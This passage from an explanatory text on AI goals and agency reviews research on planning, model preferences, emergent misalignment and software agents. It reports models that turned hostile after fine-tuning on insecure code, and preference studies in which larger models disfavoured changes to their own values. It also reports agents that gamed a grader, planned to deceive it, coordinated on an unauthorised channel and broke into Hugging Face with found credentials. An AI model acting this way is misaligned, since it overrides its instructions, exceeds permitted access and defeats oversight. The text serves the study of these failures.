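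They used a second network to break the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The earlier words in the line also changed, dropping the comparison with a starving animal and describing the hunger as a powerful habit. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the feature for the rhyming sound made the model end the line with "jaguar".

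The researchers also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The same change had no effect at other places in the couplet they studied in detail. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans.

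Three studies in 2026 looked for the same thing in models that outsiders can download and examine. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic's evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for 85 lines with the other. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line.

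This changed the rhyme in all the models. In all but the weakest, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme normally did. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in the middle were leading up to the rhyme. They gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and had it complete the line. It supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with.

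The altered rhymes have a more modest explanation. In most of the models, the change worked only at the last word of the first line, so it may simply have altered the model's record of the sound it had to match, as if the line had ended in "night". Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* on three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. At the line break, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme in the larger models of all three families. But replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme made only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switch to the new rhyme often, in up to 63 per cent of cases. The others continued to draw on the last word of the first line as they wrote.

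*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it. The simplest test asks for the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many of the mistakes. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to fit it.

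The 2026 studies confirm that some language models plan ahead and that larger ones generally do so more, but they disagree about how common planning is, partly because they define it differently. The models that Ma and Rui found looking back at the rhyme word resemble a heat-seeking missile, which keeps sensing its target. Gemma-3-27B and Claude are more like a missile that stores its target's coordinates, since changing what they have stored changes the line they write.

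This is good evidence that the model internally represents a thin goal. The evidence would be stronger if researchers forced an unexpected word into the middle of the line and the model found another way to reach "rabbit". Nobody wrote the method or chose the word, but the goal lasts for only one line and serves the user's request, so it is a sub-goal of the kind Elena Popa describes. The experiment is not evidence of a thick goal, because the model wrote towards "green" just as readily when researchers inserted that word, and nothing suggests that the change mattered to it.

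The result also complicates the role-play view. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot playing 20 questions doesn't commit to an object until it has to. In the couplet, Claude had two candidate rhymes ready before it wrote the line, and one of them determined how the line went. A chatbot may commit to some things and leave others open, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

### Consistent preferences

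In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim to have found something much larger than the aim of making a rhyme, a system of values that developers didn't intend. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B".

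From many such answers they calculated a utility for each event, a number for how much the model favours it. Their formula treats each utility as slightly uncertain, with an average μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

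Numbers can represent a model's preferences only if its choices are consistent. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, their preferences form a cycle that no set of numbers can represent. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. In the largest models, under 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest calculated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

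Some of the values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That ratio needs careful interpretation because of how the study calculated it. The study modelled the utility of N lives as a × ln(N) + b, fitting a and b separately for each country. If a is the same for two countries, ten lives in one have the same utility as one life in the other when the second country's b is higher by a × ln(10), or about 2.3a. If a is small, meaning that the model's answers depend only weakly on the number of lives, a slight preference for one country's name can therefore produce a very large exchange rate.

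Critics of such studies also object that a model's answers shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues addressed one version of this problem by asking about each pair in both orders and pooling the answers. This method reasonably counts a model that always picks whatever is labelled "A" as indifferent, but it doesn't test the effect of different phrasing. They also report that a model whose choices rank one country's people above another's may deny any such preference when asked directly. People's choices shift with wording too, so this doesn't prove that the model has no preferences, but it makes it hard to say which set of answers shows them.

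Even perfectly stable answers would not amount to a goal. SCHUFA's credit score ranks millions of people without cycles, because numbers can't form them, yet it isn't trying to bring anything about. The free answers are closer to a thin goal, since the model picks an outcome without being given options. But saying which painting it would save has no effect on the painting. The same ranking would support a thin goal only if it predicted what a model does when its actions have effects.

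In the preference study, larger models gave low rankings to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strongest ones, had reversed. This could be a sign of a thick goal, since we would expect a system to protect an end it had adopted as its own. But Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. A model that only predicts text might also give the same answers, because people tend to dislike the idea of someone rewriting their values and have often written about it. The study therefore doesn't yet support either kind of goal.

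### How hard a chatbot tries

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues test models in a simulated world containing three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about a centimetre. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, and averaging 16 halves it again.

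A model might build a poor tower because it can't measure well or because it doesn't bother to. To tell these apart, the researchers first tested each skill separately and used the results to estimate how well the model would do if it used its abilities fully. The score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's actual result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the estimated best result its abilities allow. If towers built at random average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and its abilities would allow 17.5, the score is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it achieves the best result those abilities allow.

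Most of the eight models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to score slightly below 1 on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

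These results support attributing a thin goal to the models, one set by the user. In another task, the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The two best models corrected for these disturbances well enough to get very high scores, and a thin goal requires that kind of correction. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score probably measures something fairly stable about each of them. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

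A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model has weak goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and that aim would compete with careful measuring. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, so they couldn't detect other goals.

Arghal and colleagues found a competing aim when they tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on navigating a grid described in text. When the model needed a key to get through a locked door, it succeeded every time. They then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests behaved similarly, but its reward had made keys valuable. Nobody is known to have rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for collecting keys, and Arghal and colleagues suspect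 that it learned to associate keys with progress from text about games.

The researchers also looked for the goal inside the model. A probe trained on the model's activations from before it began to reason could usually place the exit within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves were right for the map that the probe recovered, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But altering the activations at a single layer didn't change the model's moves. The researchers could change them only by altering every layer at once, so they haven't yet shown that the model uses the recovered map to choose its moves.

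The model therefore has a thin goal of reaching the exit, which came from the prompt. It also has a weaker tendency to move towards keys, a tendency that did not come from the prompt and may be only a habit of association. This did little harm in this grid, where the model still reached the exit in 98.9 per cent of runs with the useless key.

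## A fine-tuned chatbot that surprised researchers: opacity and unpredictability

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a surprising result from fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chatbot models. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of specialised examples, and in this case the examples taught it to write insecure computer code. Afterwards, when the researchers asked it about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

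This chatbot is deterministic, but nobody wrote the rule it follows and nobody foresaw its behaviour. People who call AI unpredictable often fail to separate these three issues.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user who seemed to be a beginner asked for a simple program, and the assistant supplied one with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the trained model neutral questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Evans told Filan (2025), in *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, that the model sometimes chose the architects of the Holocaust and at other times Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

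The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reasonably suspect that choosing the eight questions afterwards inflated the higher figure. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts.

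In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) explained that three comparison models helped isolate the cause. One was trained on similar requests with secure code in the answers, and it stayed almost entirely normal. In another's training data, users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and this model seemed normal too. The cause was therefore apparently giving bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it. The third, a "jailbroken" model trained to comply with harmful requests, rarely gave hostile answers to neutral questions, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

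The team found the effect by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own habits. A model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned, which made Betley curious enough to try it on unrelated questions. Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the team's summary, quoted by Boing Boing (2025), respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey was small, but Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

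### Why bad code might produce a bad character

According to Evans, fine-tuning makes insecure answers more probable, and one way to do that is to make the assistant more malicious in general. Every fine-tuning example pushes the model in that direction.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the push could be. Suppose the model starts with a 99.9 per cent probability on a careful assistant, who writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, and 0.1 per cent on a malicious one, who does so 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 90. Its probability rises to about 8 per cent after one example and 89 per cent after two. Real training adjusts the model gradually and doesn't apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but it also shifts the model towards whatever makes the examples more probable.

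An assistant that is malicious only when writing code would fit the examples equally well, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit CoinRun's levels. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow version, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the malicious assistant inside the model. They work at OpenAI, so they had access to GPT-4o's activations. Like the researchers who studied Claude's rhymes, they used a second network to break the activations into features, in this case about 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning and added each in turn to the activations of the ordinary GPT-4o. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest, which they named the "toxic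 persona" feature, normally responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations suppressed them.

Further training also reduced the misaligned answers, to 0.1 per cent with about 120 examples of secure code and to 0.5 per cent with a similar amount of correct health advice.

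Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four models with public weights. Adding a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

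### Later doubts about the cure and the cause

Training on harmless examples removed less of the misalignment than it first appeared to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in a control that had originally seemed free of it. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code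 that users had requested for education became misaligned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

Not every model shows the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Stopping the training earlier often prevented it, with little loss of the skill the model was learning. Other training data can produce the effect in far smaller models, including one with half a billion weights, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned, which makes such results hard to compare.

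Training data can cause misalignment without being harmful itself. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to maths problems. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent as the maths became more wrong. When given a choice of answers, the trained model still assigned more probability to the true ones. The researchers suspect the misalignment comes from this conflict between what the model writes and what it still represents as true.

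Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model simply acquires an evil character. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. The closer the prompt, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Both sides may be partly right, since some prompts could bring out a character more easily than others.

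### A fixed calculation with varying answers

The fine-tuned model might name Gandhi in one conversation and a Nazi in the next, which makes it look as if it isn't deterministic. But its weights are the same in both, and so, apart from rounding, are the probabilities it calculates for the first word of its answer. The difference arises when the software draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much randomness there is. If the model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, the software picks it with probability

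pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, which Betley's team used, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and at zero it always does. The variation is therefore deliberate, and a developer can remove most of it by setting the temperature to zero.

Some variation remains even at zero temperature. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B was given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

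Rounding is the underlying cause. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the huge sum. A company's servers handle many users' requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chips add things up. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one comes out ahead, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the group size, all 1,000 texts were identical. (The price was speed. A separate test took 42 seconds instead of 26.)

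So a trained model is a fixed calculation, like a program written by hand. Knowing this would not have helped anyone predict the hostile answers. If Betley's team had removed every source of randomness, they could have repeated each answer exactly, but they would still have had to run the model to find out what each answer was.

### Nobody wrote the hostility

Betley's team chose the examples, and OpenAI's engineers wrote the training program. Neither group wrote a rule telling the chatbot to be hostile, and the 6,000 examples were all about code. Arthur Samuel, who held that a machine puts out only what someone has put in, could point to the villains in the web documents, which people did write. But those people were writing stories rather than instructions for a chatbot, and the training connected their villains with insecure code.

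Reading the training data is also a poor substitute for reading a written rule like Robodebt's. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two automatic filters over training sets that taught a model a single false fact about a news event. The filters flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any set as harmful, yet training on some of these sets misaligned the model. The same filters flagged at least 76 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

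### Learning what a model does by testing it

Developers therefore learn much of what a model does by trying it out. Wang and colleagues mention that an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained without the usual refusals, recommended suicide to users unprompted. They call this a previously unknown behaviour. Developers who rely on testing will find only what their tests happen to cover, and nobody who didn't know about the recipes would think to ask about boredom on a fishing trip.

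Norbert Wiener's worry about understanding that comes too late applies here, though the delay did no damage. Betley's team noticed the effect in November 2024, and OpenAI published its account of the features the following June. Nobody foresaw emergent misalignment in 2024, but that doesn't mean it was unforeseeable, and researchers have since become better at predicting it. Besides Li and colleagues, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

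### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Testing matters so much because the models are opaque. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and each needs a different remedy. The first is secrecy. SCHUFA told OQ that the weights in her credit score were trade secrets, but a court can order a company to disclose them. The second is a lack of expertise. Most people who received a Robodebt letter couldn't have read the program's code, but a programmer could have quickly explained it to them. The third is scale, which keeps even experts with full access from understanding a model.

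GPT-4o is opaque in all three ways. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't tell when the misalignment appeared during training because OpenAI doesn't share the intermediate versions with outsiders. Wang and colleagues were insiders and experts, but they still needed a second network to make sense of the activations. Publishing a model's weights, as the makers of Qwen do, removes the secrecy but not the opacity that comes from the model's scale.

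Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, can now partly explain why a model behaves as it does. Researchers can find a model's representation of a planned rhyme or a villainous character and show by experiment that it affects what the model writes. They can sometimes also detect early signs of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the model still passed every test for misalignment.

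Researchers can't yet recover the whole rule, or reliably predict what a model will do. Wang and colleagues admit that they had an easy case, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. Findings from one model may also not hold in another. Li and colleagues identified the pattern of activations associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but when they removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the copy's misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that measures of character traits like dishonesty could detect false training data, but not predict how badly it would misalign the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment, and traces some very fast cures to differences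 in the length of the training answers.

### Rice's theorem

Mathematics seems to offer a deeper reason why programs are unpredictable. Lance Fortnow cited Rice's theorem when he argued that a program can be too complex to understand and still not want anything. Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. According to the theorem, no general procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has that property.

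For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever print an insult. We could take any program P that prints nothing and write a new program that runs P and then prints an insult. The new program would print the insult if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such P finishes or runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do that.

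This argument doesn't depend on training. P could be ten lines that a student wrote by hand, so the theorem can't establish a difference in kind between written and learned systems. It also doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to analyze, and some programs, such as Russell and Norvig's two-square vacuum cleaner, are easy to predict.

The theorem fits a language model rather badly. To produce one token, the model does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and it can accept only a limited length of text. In principle someone could try every possible prompt, but the task is too large, which is the kind of opacity that scale produces. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

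### From "unpredictable" to "agent"

Fortnow is right that a system can keep surprising its makers without having a mind of its own. The weather, for example, has no goals, yet forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular village in six weeks' time, because tiny differences in today's air grow into large ones, much as a rounding error grew into a different biography of Feynman. Predictability doesn't rule out goals either, since a thermostat is entirely predictable and has a goal in the thin sense.

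A strong chess program can have unpredictable moves and a predictable result. An amateur who plays AlphaZero can't predict its next move, and if they always could, they would play as well as it does. But they can be almost certain that it will win, even if they try a different opening. This combination is good evidence of a thin goal, and the predictable part of AlphaZero's behaviour justifies calling it an agent. A predictable outcome isn't enough by itself, since we can also predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though the air doesn't use any information about July to get there.

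The fine-tuned GPT-4o doesn't show this combination. It named Nazis in some answers and Gandhi in others, and there is no known end state that both would serve. Filan remarked that inviting Nazis to dinner is a mistake for a model that is trying to be evil, since it reveals its intent. Evans said that the tests had mostly consisted of questions and hadn't shown whether the model could carry out harmful actions. On this evidence, fine-tuning gave the model a tendency to write like a certain kind of character, which doesn't amount to a goal even in the thin sense. A better test would be to give the model a task in which doing harm takes several steps, block one of them, and see whether it finds another way.

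### Differences of kind and of degree

Rules that a person wrote differ in kind from rules that a model learned in training. Many systems contain both, such as a missile with a trained seeker and a written steering law, but we can usually tell which kind each part uses. The person who wrote a rule can say what a particular line is for, and if the line does something else, it has a bug. The people who trained a model can explain why they chose their examples, but nobody chose the value of any particular weight, and the only explanation for it may be that it helped to reduce the model's error.

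Opacity and unpredictability are both matters of degree. Anyone can read the mail filter with two weights, even though it was learned, while no single person understands all the millions of lines of handwritten code in a modern operating system. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict its moves, and Robodebt's officials were probably surprised when it counted some people's earnings twice. Large trained models are among the most opaque and least predictable systems, because they have billions of weights and nobody documented what the weights do.

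Milton Mueller's assurance that people can reprogram a misbehaving machine also holds better for written software than for trained models. Fixes to written software sometimes break other things, but the programmer can read the new code and see what has changed. Dubiński and colleagues had to test their retrained models instead, and they found the remaining fault only because they thought to ask for an answer in Python.

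## Software agents in 2026: long tasks, incidents and who set the goal

The fine-tuned GPT-4o mostly answered questions, so researchers had little chance to see whether it would pursue a particular outcome. Software agents provide much more evidence because they can work for days, editing files, running programs and sending messages, and have to deal with whatever goes wrong.

### How a software agent works

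A software agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a text containing the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished or uses up its budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the logs of these runs, called transcripts, as well as the scores, because a score doesn't show how the agent achieved it.

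The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it keeps notes in files and reads them again later.

Suppose a shop owner types: "The March sales total looks €12,000 too high. Find out why and fix the report, but don't change the original orders."

1. The model lists the files and opens the report. The report adds up 4,310 orders, but the order system shows 4,307.
2. The model sets out to find the three extra orders and writes a short program to look for repeated order numbers.
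3. The program crashes. The model reads the error message, corrects the program and runs it again.
4. The program finds three orders that someone entered twice, worth €12,000 together. The model saves this in its notes, along with the instruction to leave the originals alone.
5. It changes the report to count each order number once, and checks that the total has fallen by €12,000.

The owner gave the model two goals, to get the total right and to leave the orders unchanged. The model set other goals itself, such as finding the extra orders and getting its program to run, because they helped it achieve those two. It also recovered when the program crashed, so it had the owner's goals in at least the thin sense.

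Suppose the model can't find the cause. It could say so, or it could subtract €12,000, which would satisfy anyone who looked only at the total. If it subtracts the money, the tool reading is that it followed the instruction to fix the report too persistently. The agent reading is that it pursued an aim nobody gave it, such as making the total look right. The owner could test this by adding that "I couldn't find the cause" is an acceptable answer. A model that was only trying too hard to follow the instruction should then give that answer, while one that aims at a plausible total would still subtract the money.

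### Tool AI and agent AI

People argued about whether to build software agents long before language models could run them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an early AI safety organisation for overlooking what he called tool AI. In his terms, an agent works out which action would best achieve some result and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only shows the user the best action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, displays a route, and the user does the driving. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI might work like this, which would avoid much of the danger.

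The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn tools into agents anyway, for two reasons. An agent is more useful, because nobody has to approve and carry out each step. It is also better at learning, because it can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think. On learning, Chai and Railton similarly write that an agent acts on expectations that may turn out wrong, so every exercise of agency is also an experiment.

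Developers have mostly built agents, as Branwen predicted. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines for about $20,000, without active human intervention. But Branwen's argument is about what people have reasons to build. It doesn't show that tools are unsafe or that nobody can keep a system as a tool. Karnofsky's distinction is still useful because it identifies the chance to check each action before it happens as what people give up when they start the loop.

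### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the run, and people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led the attempt, occasionally told the agents what to work on first, such as a theorem of Barry Mazur's.

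The outline of the proof came from published mathematics. A counterexample to Fermat's claim would define an unusual curve. The proof shows that this curve would have to match an object called a modular form, and that the form would have to belong to an empty set. Each step depends on other theorems, which depend on others in turn. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines.

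Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared graph of the statements and what each one depended on, so an agent could see what still needed proving.

People predicted the result only roughly. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. About five hours later, an agent reread the statements to work out which of Mazur's published arguments the proof had followed.

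The project also illustrates Branwen's first reason. If a person had spent one minute approving each of the 29,511 theorems, the approvals would have taken about 61 eight-hour days.

The tool reading fits this case well. People set the final goal, and the agents' sub-goals served it, which is how Elena Popa describes a machine's sub-goals. The agents also gave up sub-goals that stopped being useful. On the ninth day, one agent found what it called a beautiful route to a lemma, noticed that the route needed a result nobody had proved yet, and returned to its earlier plan. Fewer than 3 per cent of the platform's total of about 30,300 theorems went unused, and some dead ends are normal in research.

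The agents' excitement when the final theorem was proved is poor evidence that they have goals, since a model playing a mathematician would write the same thing. A better test would be to withdraw the final theorem from the assignment halfway through and see whether the agents kept working towards it, since a system that was only carrying out the assignment should stop.

### The Hugging Face incident

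Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of the company's servers. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The independent investigators, two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report covers the period up to 13 July and draws on about 1,300 transcripts. These were far too long for three people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Sol was also one of the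 two models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. The main events are fairly certain, because OpenAI's account matches theirs, but the finer points about what agents were thinking are less certain.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Agents were told to use only that weakness and that any other approach would fail. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had impossible tasks, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness.

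On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they started several large projects to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting it.

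The agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information, and asked whether anyone had login details. Another agent found some on 10 July. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. About 700 took part. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Other agents were active inside OpenAI's systems until a security alert on 19 July.

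### Who set the goal of attacking Hugging Face?

The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. The first-hand reports support his claim that no human supplied the goal, but the rest of his account is too simple. One agent asked for access to one dataset. Others found the login details, turned the search into an attack and organised it. The agents also had several aims, with different origins.

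| Aim | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Retrieve the flag through the specified weakness | OpenAI's instructions |
| Get a passing score in some other way | No instruction; training had rewarded similar cheating |
| Get into Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked | One agent's request, which other agents took up and extended |
| Run an experiment that might ruin the agent's own task | Assignments from other agents |

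OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats the agents as tools, describing their actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. OpenAI's figures offer some support for this. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents mostly worked on the tasks they could do, and a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had.

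The agents were pursuing the score, not carrying out their instructions too persistently, because the instructions ruled out what they did. "Do the task as instructed" and "get a passing score" lead to the same behaviour on most tasks, much as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" did in CoinRun, but they lead to different behaviour when the task is impossible. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced it. Milton Mueller could fairly call this a glitch in the reward structure. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a boat-racing game like the one in his example, and it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. The glitch explains how the agents came to have this aim, but they still had it, even though nobody wanted them to.

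The fourth row of the table is the best evidence that some agents acted for more than their own scores. Wijk and colleagues report that agents volunteered for experiments to give other agents information, even though a failed experiment would probably ruin the volunteer's own run. Some agents recruited volunteers, and one recruiter argued that the agent it was approaching had no score left to lose, while the experiment could save hundreds. The recruiter may have been right, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and this makes the sacrifice less impressive.

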